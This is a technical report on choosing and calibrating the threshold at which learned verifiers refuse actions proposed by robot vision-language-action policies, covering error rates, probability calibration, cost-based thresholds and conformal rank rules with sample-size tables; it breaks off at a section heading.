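# Setting the unsafe-action threshold for learned verifiers of robot actions

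## What an action verifier does and what its threshold decides

An action verifier is a learned model that scores a robot's proposed action before the robot carries it out. Another model, called the policy, proposes the action. Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, usually in short sequences that cover a fraction of a second. These policies typically have built-in randomness, so the same image and instruction can produce different motions. One motion may set a cup down cleanly while another knocks over the bottle beside it.

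The verifier takes the scene and one candidate action as input and returns a score. In some published systems a higher score means a safer action, but in this report it always means the action is more likely to be unsafe. The robot refuses any action whose score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones.

### From proposal to motion

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loop. The policy proposes a chunk of five actions. The verifier takes in the instruction, the camera images, the robot's joint state and the chunk, and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the chunk is valid. If the confidence is 0.275 or more, the robot executes the chunk. (Under the convention above, the robot refuses any chunk that scores over 0.725.) If the confidence is lower, the policy uses fresh random noise to propose another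 chunk and the verifier scores that one, up to a limit of five. On LIBERO, a common suite of simulated tabletop tasks, the policy needed 1.3 to 2.0 attempts per step on average, and each check took about 184 milliseconds. The verifier stays off for the first 20 steps so that it does not block preparatory movements.

If the verifier refuses every candidate chunk, the robot still has to do something. Sun and colleagues let it execute the refused chunk that a second output of the verifier rates best for the task. This keeps the arm moving, but the threshold then can't prevent a bad action when every candidate looks bad. Other designs use a backup action, whose safety is a separate problem. The wrapper in *HazardArena* (2026) holds the arm still and can open the gripper, while Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, hand control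 to a backup policy. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) have no threshold. They sample several candidates and execute the one with the best score, however poor it is.

### Where the labels come from

Someone has to define "unsafe" in the training data before setting a threshold on the score, and that definition affects every later error rate.

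Actions are easiest to label as safe or unsafe in a simulator. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) labels an episode unsafe if a bystander object moves more than 5 mm, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the arm hits itself, or a carried object tilts too far (15 degrees in most tests). Because a simulator can restore the same state repeatedly, Bolla could run and label all 16 candidate actions at each of 46,202 decisions. A physical robot executes only one candidate per decision, so the outcomes of the others stay unknown.

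With a seemingly simple alternative, a force limit, the violation rate depends heavily on the number chosen, as Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) show in *BOKBO*. With a single 50-newton limit for all tasks, 45% of their policy's actions counted as violations, partly because expert demonstrations broke the same limit in 92% of the tasks that involved handling butter. When they set each task's limit a little above the force experts normally use, the violation rate dropped to 8.6% (though the per-task rates they list average nearer 5% if every task counts equally). Their limit for butter was 260 newtons, so if the two simulations measure force in the same way, a 230-newton push on the butter is safe under their rule but unsafe under Bolla's.

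People can supply the labels too. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, describes a driving system called HG-DAgger in which a human supervisor takes over when the car gets into trouble. The takeovers mark the states where the policy needed help, and HG-DAgger's developers used them to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a vision-language model scores behaviour against a rubric during training but is not used once the robot is running.

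The easiest labels to collect come from recorded successes and failures. The verifiers in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and in Park and colleagues' work learn from how each recorded run ended. This method labels every action in a failed run as a failure, including the harmless ones from before anything went wrong. Sun and colleagues start with an estimate of how much an action chunk helps the task, then subtract a penalty if the chunk shortly precedes a failure such as a collision or a drop. A chunk can therefore count as "invalid" just because it is unhelpful.

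### Counting the errors

Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 candidate actions in familiar scenes, and 500 of them are unsafe. The verifier accepts 10 of the unsafe actions and refuses 1,900 of the 9,500 safe ones. In a new scene, 2,000 of 10,000 candidates are unsafe, and the verifier accepts more of them. These numbers are invented, and each candidate counts as a separate decision, which isn't the case for a robot that picks the best of several candidates.

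| | Familiar scenes | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates | 500 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe candidates accepted | 10 | 300 |
| Safe candidates | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Safe candidates refused | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Candidates executed | 7,610 | 6,700 |
| False-accept rate | 10 of 500 = 2% | 300 of 2,000 = 15% |
| False-refusal rate | 1,900 of 9,500 = 20% | 1,600 of 8,000 = 20% |
| Unsafe share of executed actions | 10 of 7,610 ≈ 0.13% | 300 of 6,700 ≈ 4.5% |
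| Accepted and unsafe, as a share of all decisions | 10 of 10,000 = 0.1% | 300 of 10,000 = 3% |

The false-accept rate is the share of unsafe candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-refusal rate is the share of safe candidates that it refuses. Neither rate depends on how common unsafe candidates are, but the unsafe share of executed actions does, and a person standing next to the robot would care about that share. It rises about 34-fold between the two columns, although the false-accept rate rises only 7.5-fold. If the false-accept rate had stayed at 2% in the new scene, 40 of 6,440 executed actions would have been unsafe. That is about 0.6%, still nearly five times the share in the familiar scene.

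Papers use different names for the two errors. Mootz and colleagues call them misses and refusals, while Sun and colleagues call them false passes and false rejects. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use the false-negative rate on collisions as their main safety statistic and report that their full system lowers it from 0.21 to 0.14 "at matched recall". That is puzzling because recall is normally one minus the false-negative rate, so systems with the same recall should have the same false-negative rate.

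Sun and colleagues report a false-accept rate of 2.0% and a false-refusal rate of 4.9% on their test set. They say 20% of the actions in that set are invalid, but their precision and accuracy figures fit a set with about 11%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the two error rates, but it does affect the share of accepted actions that would be invalid, which is roughly 0.5% if the set has 20% invalid actions and 0.3% if it has 11%.

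The last two rows of the table are also easy to confuse. Singh and colleagues state a guarantee about the share of executed actions that are unsafe, with a target of 5%. But to set the threshold, they divide the number of accepted unsafe actions by the number of all decisions, including those where the robot abstained. In their main experiment, the robot acted on 78% of decisions, so capping this rate at 5% would allow up to 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe.

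### Ordering actions and meaning what the number says

A verifier's score can be good in two separate ways. It ranks well if unsafe actions tend to score higher than safe ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is calibrated if it matches how often actions turn out to be unsafe, so that about 30% of actions scored 0.3 are unsafe. Halving every calibrated score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the scores understate the risk. Zhong and colleagues added a calibration term to their training and cut the average gap between score and observed frequency by a factor of 3.5, with no loss in how well the score separated good from bad.

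Some training methods give the score no fixed meaning. Zhao and colleagues train on pairs of actions in the same scene, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score in one kitchen and subtracting 10 in another would not change the loss. The scores may rank the candidates within each kitchen very well, but a 4 in one kitchen need not mean the same as a 4 in the other, so a single threshold for both would work only by luck or after some later adjustment. Park and colleagues' verifier has a milder version of the problem. It trains on successes and failures in equal proportion, so even an ideal score of one half means that an action is equally typical of both, not that it has an even chance of failing on a robot that usually succeeds.

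Moving a verifier's threshold trades false accepts against false refusals. It can't reduce both, because it doesn't change how the verifier ranks actions. When Sun and colleagues compare versions of their verifier, the false-accept rate falls from 5.0% to 2.0% between the last two versions, and the false-refusal rate falls from 23.1% to 4.9%. They credit a calibrated probability threshold for this improvement, but since both rates fell, the ranking must have improved as well.

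A threshold can also meet its target on a nearly useless score. Mootz and colleagues note that their method of setting the threshold caps the false-accept rate for any classifier, even a badly trained one, but that a worse classifier typically refuses more safe actions. A score with no relation to safety can meet a 2% false-accept target only by refusing about 98% of all actions. *CheckVLA* (2026) reports a similar control experiment, which shuffled the training data so that actions no longer matched their consequences, then refitted the threshold to the same target false-alarm rate. The detector trained on shuffled data ranked events much worse and raised its alarms at worse times.

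Bolla's results show how a respectable AUROC can mislead. When Bolla pooled all decisions, learned verifiers given the candidate action reached AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864, but a verifier given only the scene also reached 0.864. Among the 16 candidates at a single moment, the verifiers given the action reached only 0.551 to 0.560, barely above chance. They had learned which situations are dangerous but very little about which action to take in them. A threshold on such a score would tend to refuse or accept all the candidates at a given moment together, and its false refusals would be concentrated in the difficult situations where the robot most needs a usable option. This is one author's work in simulation, and only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates, so better data might well produce a better ranking. The results are still a good reason to check which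 actions were compared in any reported AUROC.

### When tomorrow's scenes differ from yesterday's

Developers usually set the threshold on a calibration set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The strongest guarantees come from conformal calibration, which sets the threshold by the rank of the calibration scores and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. It does assume that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new unsafe action is then no more likely to have a deceptively low score than the unsafe actions already in the set. According to Mootz and colleagues, it is enough that the old and new examples come independently from one distribution and that the developers fixed the scoring function before they looked at the calibration examples.

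An out-of-distribution scene comes from conditions that the training or calibration data do not represent, such as glassware when all the examples were wooden blocks, or low sun through a window. The guarantee that Mootz and colleagues prove concerns only unsafe actions, so it still holds if unsafe proposals become more frequent but remain of the same kind, as in the 0.6% case above. The false-accept rate can rise from 2% to 15% only if the unsafe actions score differently from those in the calibration set, for instance because the verifier's training data contained no examples of objects shattering.

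Runs can differ from the calibration data even when the scenery stays the same. Wan and colleagues note that filtering runs by the verifier's scores leaves a different pool from the one used for calibration, and that training a policy against the verifier shifts the policy's behaviour towards actions the verifier wrongly approves.

### Cheap verdicts and trustworthy ones

Most robot verifiers judge something other than safety. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, success detectors judge whether the robot completed the task, and reward models often estimate its progress or how well it is doing. Safety and constraint checks are one category, alongside task success, progress, execution quality and human preference. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) provides strong evidence against reusing a success detector as a safety check, even though success labels are plentiful. It re-examined simulated runs for excessive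 force, disturbed objects and similar violations, and found that fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

Wan and colleagues sort verifiers by the source of judgment: a person, a written rule or formal proof, a trained network, or the policy's own internal signals. They compare the groups on availability, meaning how easily, early and often they can give verdicts, and on credibility, meaning how much can be inferred about the task from a high score. Across the four groups, credibility falls as availability rises. This is a qualitative reading of the literature, and a particular learned verifier could be more credible than a badly written rule. But the pattern fairly describes learned safety verifiers. Such a model can judge an action in milliseconds,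 before the arm moves, in scenes for which nobody has written a rule, but its verdicts are only as good as the coverage of its training data.

The harm an error does also depends on how the verifier is used. When a verifier picks training data, a few wrong verdicts average out over the dataset. Errors don't average out when it decides whether an action may run, and Wan and colleagues list hardware damage as the consequence of a mistake there. They add that a runtime check faces candidates produced by something like a search for its blind spots. A loop that resamples until a candidate passes is a modest search of that kind, but all the accuracy figures they collected came from candidates that had not been selected this way.

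Researchers take four views on how to set the threshold under these conditions. One is to turn the score into a calibrated probability of harm and refuse an action when the expected loss from executing it exceeds the expected loss from refusing it. Mootz and colleagues instead use held-out unsafe actions and set the threshold low enough that the verifier would catch nearly all of them. Others have few recorded failures, so they use only successful runs and refuse any action that scores as too different from them. This limits false alarms but does not limit how often unsafe actions are accepted. Zhong and colleagues use the learned score to rank candidate actions and refuse actions through a fixed check on the robot's geometry and limits, which the learned model cannot override.

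## Setting the threshold from a calibrated probability and the costs of error

If a verifier's score is a calibrated probability of harm, the threshold depends only on how bad each kind of mistake is, so developers can calculate it instead of finding it by trial and error.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate action is unsafe. Let $C_{\text{accept}}$ be the cost of executing an unsafe action and $C_{\text{refuse}}$ the cost of refusing a safe one, each measured against the cost of the right decision. Executing the action has an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{accept}}$, and refusing it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{\text{refuse}}$. The robot should execute the action when

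$$p\,C_{\text{accept}} < (1-p)\,C_{\text{refuse}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{accept}} + C_{\text{refuse}}}.$$

If executing an unsafe action costs 199 and refusing a safe one costs 1, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.005. If everyone then leaves the room and the cost of an unsafe action drops to 19, the threshold rises to 0.05, with no need to retrain the verifier or collect new labels.

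The harm from a refusal can also change. In the resampling loop that Sun and colleagues use, an early refusal leads to little more than another proposal and another check, while a fifth refusal leaves the robot with no approved action. The threshold should therefore be strictest on the first attempt.

Thresholding a calibrated probability also limits the unsafe share of executed actions. If every executed action has a $p$ below 0.005, then on average fewer than 0.5% of executed actions are unsafe, however common unsafe proposals are. A cap on the false-accept rate doesn't guarantee this. The limit applies to each action, though, so 50 independent actions just under the threshold would still have a 22% chance of including at least one unsafe action. If that risk is unacceptable, $C_{\text{accept}}$ has been set too low.

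Any threshold on a probability implies a ratio of error costs, even if nobody chose that ratio. Sun and colleagues' threshold of 0.725 implies that refusing a good chunk is 2.6 times as costly as executing an invalid one. This may be reasonable when "invalid" includes merely unhelpful chunks, but it would be a strange choice for collisions with people.

Youden's statistic, a common way to pick a threshold from labelled data, also sets a cost ratio implicitly. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) mentions it as an option for its monitor of a policy's internal state. The statistic selects the threshold with the smallest sum of false-accept and false-refusal rates. For a calibrated probability, that threshold equals the share of unsafe cases in the data. With 5% unsafe cases, the threshold is 0.05, which implies a cost ratio of 19 to 1 between a false accept and a false refusal. With 20%,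 it is 0.2, which implies 4 to 1. The ratio depends on the make-up of the dataset, not on the harm at stake.

### Turning a score into a probability

A neural network's raw score is rarely a calibrated probability, so developers usually fit a correction on a calibration set. Let $s$ be the raw score, $y$ be 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

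Platt scaling fits two numbers, a stretch $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$p = \sigma(\alpha s + \beta).$$

The fit minimises the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_i [\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,]$, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$, and sets $p = \sigma(s/T)$. A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards one half. A raw score of −6 gives a probability of 0.0025 without scaling and 0.018 with a $T$ of 1.5, so scaling can cause a previously accepted action to be refused. Temperature scaling has no shift term, so it can't correct a verifier that overstates the risk of all actions alike.

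Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an action being unsafe never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration actions by score and finds the values $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_n$ that minimise $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$. Where the outcomes would break this order, it merges neighbouring actions and gives them their average outcome. The result is a step function, and its lowest step is dangerous here. If the 300 lowest-scoring calibration actions were all safe, isotonic regression assigns them a probability of exactly zero, and the robot would accept such actions however severe the harm could be. But zero unsafe actions out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, twice the threshold.

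All three methods keep the actions in the same order, apart from ties, as long as the stretch in Platt scaling is positive. They determine which raw score corresponds to 0.005, but they can't make a verifier better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

A reliability diagram shows whether the correction worked. Developers sort test actions into bins by predicted probability and plot the observed unsafe share in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ actions in $M$ bins,

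$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\,\bigr|.$$

A predictor that cannot tell successes from failures can still have a very low ECE. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictor that gave every run the average success rate from the calibration set. It had the lowest ECE of the four methods compared, 0.017, but an AUROC of only 0.500. The paper's own method had a worse ECE, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876. It also had the better Brier score, 0.068 against 0.094 for the constant predictor. The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, so lower is better, and it depends partly on how well a predictor separates successes from failures. Under the cost rule, a constant prediction would make the robot accept every action or refuse every one.

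### Calibration in current robot policies

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied four VLA policies (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) that produce actions as sequences of discrete tokens, each with a probability. Before the robot's first movement, they averaged the probabilities of the selected tokens and treated the result as the chance that the whole task would succeed. They tested the policies on four LIBERO task suites, with 500 simulated trials per suite, and added compressed versions of OpenVLA, for 22 combinations in all.

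ECE ranged from 0.046 for MolmoAct on the Object suite to 0.381 for OpenVLA on the LIBERO-10 suite, where it succeeded in 53% of trials. A high success rate didn't guarantee good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of trials on the Spatial suite but had an ECE of 0.162, most of which must be underconfidence because confidence can't exceed 100%.

Zollo and Zemel tried two remedies. One was a prompt ensemble. They had a language model write 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged the policy's confidence across them. The robot still followed the original instruction.

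| Policy and suite | Success rate | ECE, original instruction | ECE, 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.114 |

The gains were large for OpenVLA and small or absent for the other policies. The method also has a drawback for checking individual actions, because most of the averaged confidence belonged to actions that the robot did not execute. When Zollo and Zemel compared OpenVLA's first action under each rewording with its original one, all six motion coordinates matched in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, though the differences were usually small.

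Their other remedy was to apply Platt scaling separately to each dimension of the action. OpenVLA and MolmoAct output seven of these, including the gripper, and the ECE of one could be twice that of another. Zollo and Zemel fitted a stretch and a shift for each dimension $d$ and averaged the results:

$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\sigma(\alpha_d c_d + \beta_d),$$

where $c_d$ is the probability of the selected token. This consistently beat a single Platt correction, by almost 20% in some cases, with only a fifth of the trials used for fitting.

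These methods calibrate confidence in task success, not safety. Even a perfectly calibrated 99% chance of success is weak evidence about the chance of harm, since *SafeVLA-Bench* showed that successful runs often break safety rules. Zollo and Zemel caution that a well-calibrated policy may still violate physical safety constraints. In Zollo and Zemel's tests, calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse, partly because token probabilities measure the policy's confidence in its next movement, which can be high even after the policy has failed beyond recovery.

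Later work has improved the estimates but kept the same target, task success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a success predictor on a version of the Brier score covering the whole run. Huang and colleagues tested their success predictor in 151 runs on a physical arm, where ECE averaged 0.104 and was worst, at 0.158, for folding towels. Zhong and colleagues calibrate a safety prediction, but their system uses a fixed check to decide when to refuse an action. The cost rule for refusing unsafe actions is therefore mathematically sound but has had very little direct testing.

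### Too few unsafe actions near 0.005

ECE averages over all predictions, so it can hide errors in the narrow range that matters for a threshold of 0.005. Suppose a test set has 10,000 actions and the verifier scores 2,000 of them at about 0.005, but 2% of those are unsafe. If every other prediction is perfectly calibrated, ECE is only 0.003, a twelfth of the lowest figure in the table above. Yet the robot would be using a probability four times too low for the actions closest to the threshold.

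Checking that range directly takes a lot of data. If the verifier is right, 2,000 labelled actions scored at 0.005 should include about ten unsafe ones. A count of ten is compatible with true rates from about 0.24% to 0.92% (a 95% interval), so the measured rate could be off by a factor of about two either way. Zollo and Zemel ran too few trials to check rates this low. They divided 500 trials into 12 bins of about 42, and at a true failure rate of 0.5%, about four in five such bins would contain no failures. A parametric method such as Platt scaling will still produce an estimate in this range, but the estimate depends mostly on the assumed curve and on data from riskier actions.

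Narrowing the uncertainty to about 20% each way takes roughly 100 unsafe actions, which means labelling about 20,000 actions scored near the threshold. That is realistic in a simulator, since Bolla labelled about 739,000 candidates. On a physical robot, it would mean executing all 20,000 actions and causing about 100 unsafe events.

Small random errors in the estimated probability of harm add little expected cost near the threshold, but a group of actions that the verifier badly misjudges can add much more. If executing a harmful action costs 199 and refusing a safe one costs 1, executing an action with harm probability $p$ costs $199p - (1-p) = 200p - 1$ more than refusing it, measured in needless refusals. At the top of the interval, where $p$ is 0.0092, a wrong acceptance costs 0.84 of a needless refusal. At the bottom, a wrong refusal costs 0.52. An error of a factor of two in $p$ therefore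 does little damage to any single decision. But if actions scored at 0.004 include a type that causes harm 10% of the time, each action of that type that the robot executes has an expected cost of 19 needless refusals, and this may not show up in either ECE or a smooth calibration curve.

### When unsafe proposals become more common

A probability of harm combines the evidence about one action with how common unsafe actions are overall. In terms of odds, where a probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$,

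$$\text{odds of unsafe given the score} = \frac{\text{chance of this score if unsafe}}{\text{chance of this score if safe}} \times \text{overall odds of unsafe}.$$

If the unsafe share of proposals rises from 5% to 20%, the overall odds that a proposal is unsafe rise from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4, which multiplies the odds for every action by 4.75. An action scored at 0.004 then has a true probability of about 0.019 of being unsafe. The old calibration would let it through at nearly four times the acceptable risk.

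Shifts of this size occur within a single benchmark. Singh and colleagues found that the unsafe share of candidates ranged from zero for the cream cheese task to 16.3% for the tomato sauce task. The odds of a candidate being unsafe were 11 times as high for tomato sauce as for butter, where the share was 1.7%. Their verifier receives the task's identity as input, so it can learn these differences for tasks in its training data, but not for new tasks.

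If developers know the new share, they can multiply the odds by 4.75, or equivalently add 1.56 (the natural logarithm of 4.75) to the shift $\beta$ in Platt scaling. They could instead leave the scores alone and lower the threshold from 0.005 to about 0.0011. The same arithmetic removes distortions from training. Singh and colleagues gave unsafe examples about 12 times the weight of safe ones, so an ideal verifier trained that way would score an action with a true probability of 0.005 at about 0.057. Dividing the odds by 12 brings the score back to 0.005. Singh and colleagues didn't need this correction because they set their threshold by the rank of the scores.

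The correction assumes that only the share of unsafe actions has changed, and that safe and unsafe actions each still get the same range of scores, in the same proportions, as before. It also needs an estimate of the new share. A cautious developer can assume a high share and accept more refusals of safe actions.

Developers can refit the whole correction using labelled successes and failures from the new conditions. Huang and colleagues refitted it separately for two versions of LIBERO with altered objects, layouts, lighting and cameras, and average ECE was between 0.020 and 0.043. A few highly confident mistakes remained when the lighting or the meaning of the instruction changed. A robot entering an unfamiliar room also doesn't yet have the labelled runs that refitting requires.

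### Scores that compare actions only within a scene

The cost rule needs a score with the same meaning everywhere, which the pairwise training of Zhao and colleagues' verifier doesn't provide. Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, train an evaluator in a similar way, on sets of eight candidate actions generated from the same state. They rank the eight by how far each lies from the action recorded in a successful run. With the sign reversed so that a higher score is worse, the loss for a pair in which candidate $i$ should score worse than candidate $j$ is

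$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so their overall level, or offset, can again vary from one scene to another.

An offset in the scores does not affect the system that Hiratsuka and colleagues built, because the system rescales the scores within each set of eight candidates and executes a weighted average of those candidates. But eight terrible candidates can receive the same weights as eight excellent ones. The evaluator also measures closeness to a recorded action rather than harm.

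A single Platt correction applies the same shift to every scene, so the usual response of recalibrating can leave errors that differ between scenes. Suppose the corrected scores are still 2 units too high in one kitchen and 2 units too low in another. An action with a true probability of 0.005 would appear as 0.036 in the first kitchen and 0.0007 in the second. A reliability diagram that pools both kitchens could look fine because the errors partly cancel. Developers would need a diagram for each scene and, if the offsets differ, a separate shift for each, which again requires labels from every scene.

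Researchers who rank search results and advertisements face the same problem. *RD-Suite* (2023) explains that several popular ranking losses do not change when the same constant is added to every score. One remedy is to add a second loss that compares each score with its own label, which fixes the constant. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) describes a weight that trades ranking quality against calibration when the two losses are combined. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) proposes a pair of losses designed to avoid this trade-off. These results concern documents and advertisements, so it is an open question whether they carry over to robot actions.

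Offsets may also vary less in practice than is mathematically possible, since one network produces all the scores. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, trained a policy's confidence on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. On 100 test configurations from ten tasks, AUROC for the same summary of confidence rose from 0.449 to 0.733. That figure appears to pool the tasks, and if it does, offsets between them were not large enough to ruin the ranking. But Godwin tested neither calibration nor an alarm threshold, and the policy's success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

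A more reliable solution is to train on an absolute quantity. Lyu and colleagues predict each candidate's distance from an expert's action, in the same units in every scene, and use held-out examples to turn the prediction into a calibrated upper bound on that distance. Distance is still a poor substitute for harm, since a small deviation can break a glass and a large one can be a safe detour. Singh and colleagues train on whether each action exceeded a force limit, so every score has its own safety label, and adding a constant to all the scores would change the loss.

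## Setting the threshold from held-out unsafe actions

The false-accept rate depends only on how unsafe actions score, so developers can set the threshold from a sample of unsafe actions without turning the score into a probability. If 98% of a large, representative sample of unsafe actions score at or above some value, refusing every action that scores at least that value will catch about 98% of unsafe actions, whether the value is 0.005, 4 or −300. Adding a constant to every score moves the threshold by the same amount and changes no decision.

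Zhao and colleagues' pairwise training allows scores to have a different offset in each scene, but calibration can still control the overall false-accept rate. Suppose the scores again run 2 units too high in one kitchen and 2 units too low in another, and half of the unsafe proposals come from each. Calibrating on unsafe actions from both kitchens can hold the overall rate to 2%. But nearly all the accepted unsafe actions will come from the low-scoring kitchen, where the rate could be close to 4%, and the robot will refuse many safe actions in the high-scoring kitchen.

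### The rank rule and its proof

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ unsafe actions that the developers kept out of training, and let $\delta$ be the false-accept rate they are willing to tolerate. Mootz and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Compute $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, the whole part of $\delta(n+1)$.
2. Sort the $n$ scores and set the threshold $\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest.
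3. Refuse any new action that scores $\tau$ or more.

They had 598 unsafe actions and a $\delta$ of 2%, so $\delta(n+1)$ was 11.98 and the threshold was the 11th smallest score.

To see why this works, add the score of a new unsafe action, $s_{n+1}$, and line up all $n+1$ scores from lowest to highest. The robot accepts the new action only if it scores below $\tau$. In that case at most $k-1$ calibration scores are lower, so the new score occupies one of the $k$ lowest places. If the new action and the calibration actions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places. Therefore

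$$P(s_{n+1} < \tau) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

With 598 unsafe actions, the bound is 11/599, or 1.84%. Ties can't invalidate the bound, because the robot refuses an action whose score equals the threshold.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robot warning systems and confirmed that the bound holds even for a useless score. When they replaced a grasp checker's score with random numbers in one test, the share of bad grasps that passed without an alert stayed within the target, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the good grasps.

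### How many unsafe actions the rule needs

The rule requires $k$ to be at least 1, so $n$ must be at least $1/\delta - 1$. A 2% target requires at least 49 unsafe actions, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999. With only 48, the strictest available threshold is the lowest of the 48 scores, which still gives an average false-accept rate of 1/49, or 2.04%.

Luo and colleagues prove that a better use of the ranks doesn't help much. Any rule that uses only the order of the scores, and meets the target whatever their distribution, must have a false-refusal rate of at least $1-(n+1)\delta$. With 24 unsafe examples and a 2% target, that minimum is 50%. A robot could meet the target by refusing every action on a random half of its decisions and using the lowest score among the unsafe examples as its threshold on the other half, where the false-accept rate would average 4%. They conjecture that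 the limit applies to every rule, including those that use the scores' actual values.

As the number of unsafe actions grows from the minimum of 49 to 98, $k$ stays at 1, so the threshold is the lowest of more scores and the robot becomes stricter. At 98, the average false-accept rate is about 1%, and the robot refuses more safe actions than a 2% target requires. At 99, $k$ becomes 2 and the threshold rises. A threshold set by one score is also fragile, because a single safe action mislabeled as unsafe can lower it a lot.

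The $n$ in these formulas should count separate situations. Forty-nine unsafe actions from one run are close to a single example, because if the verifier misjudged one of them, it probably misjudged the rest for the same reason. Luo and colleagues therefore drew one trajectory from each driving scene, and Mootz and colleagues drew one unsafe action from each simulated episode that contained any.

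### What the 2% averages over

The probability in the proof is over random draws of both the calibration set and the new action. A developer has only one calibration set, and the true false-accept rate of the threshold set from it can be well above the target.

With 49 unsafe actions and a 2% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 49 scores. The true rate is the fraction of all unsafe actions that score below this threshold. It exceeds $x$ only if none of the 49 calibration actions falls in the lowest-scoring fraction $x$ of unsafe actions, which happens with probability $(1-x)^{49}$. That probability is 5% when $x$ is about 5.9%. The true rate averages 2% over many calibrations, but it exceeds 2% in about 37% of them and exceeds about 5.9% in one in twenty.

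If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, which narrows as $n$ grows. With the 598 unsafe actions of Mootz and colleagues, roughly 35% of calibrations would give a true rate above 2%, and 5% would give one above about 2.8%.

Whether the average is good enough depends partly on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues argue that it suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet, because the driver will probably face at most one serious collision, while the company has to worry about many failures at once. If the company calibrates once and installs the same threshold on a thousand robots, an unlucky calibration also affects all of them.

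To make a claim about one threshold, developers can test it on fresh, independent unsafe actions. If its true false-accept rate were 2% or more, the chance of refusing all 149 actions would be at most $0.98^{149}$, or 4.9%. Zero accepts in 149 trials therefore support a claim of "under 2%" with 95% confidence. With 148 trials, the chance is 5.03%, just above the 5% limit. If the verifier accepts one unsafe action, the same claim requires 236 trials.

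The same calculation applies when developers choose the threshold from the data. If they set it at the lowest score among 149 independent unsafe actions, they can be 95% confident that its true false-accept rate is below 2%.

| Target false-accept rate | Unsafe actions needed for an average bound | Unsafe actions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
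| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Confidence of 95% requires about three times as much data as the average bound. That is manageable if a simulator supplies the unsafe actions, but a heavy burden if they come from real accidents. At a 2% target, the exact binomial calculation requires 149 unsafe actions, even when the verifier catches them all. Hoeffding's inequality requires 3,745 in the same case because it doesn't account for how little a count of rare errors varies. Luo and colleagues use this inequality, so they conclude that the number of examples must grow in proportion to $1/\delta^2$, against $1/\delta$ for the average bound.

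### Neyman-Pearson classification and Learn then Test

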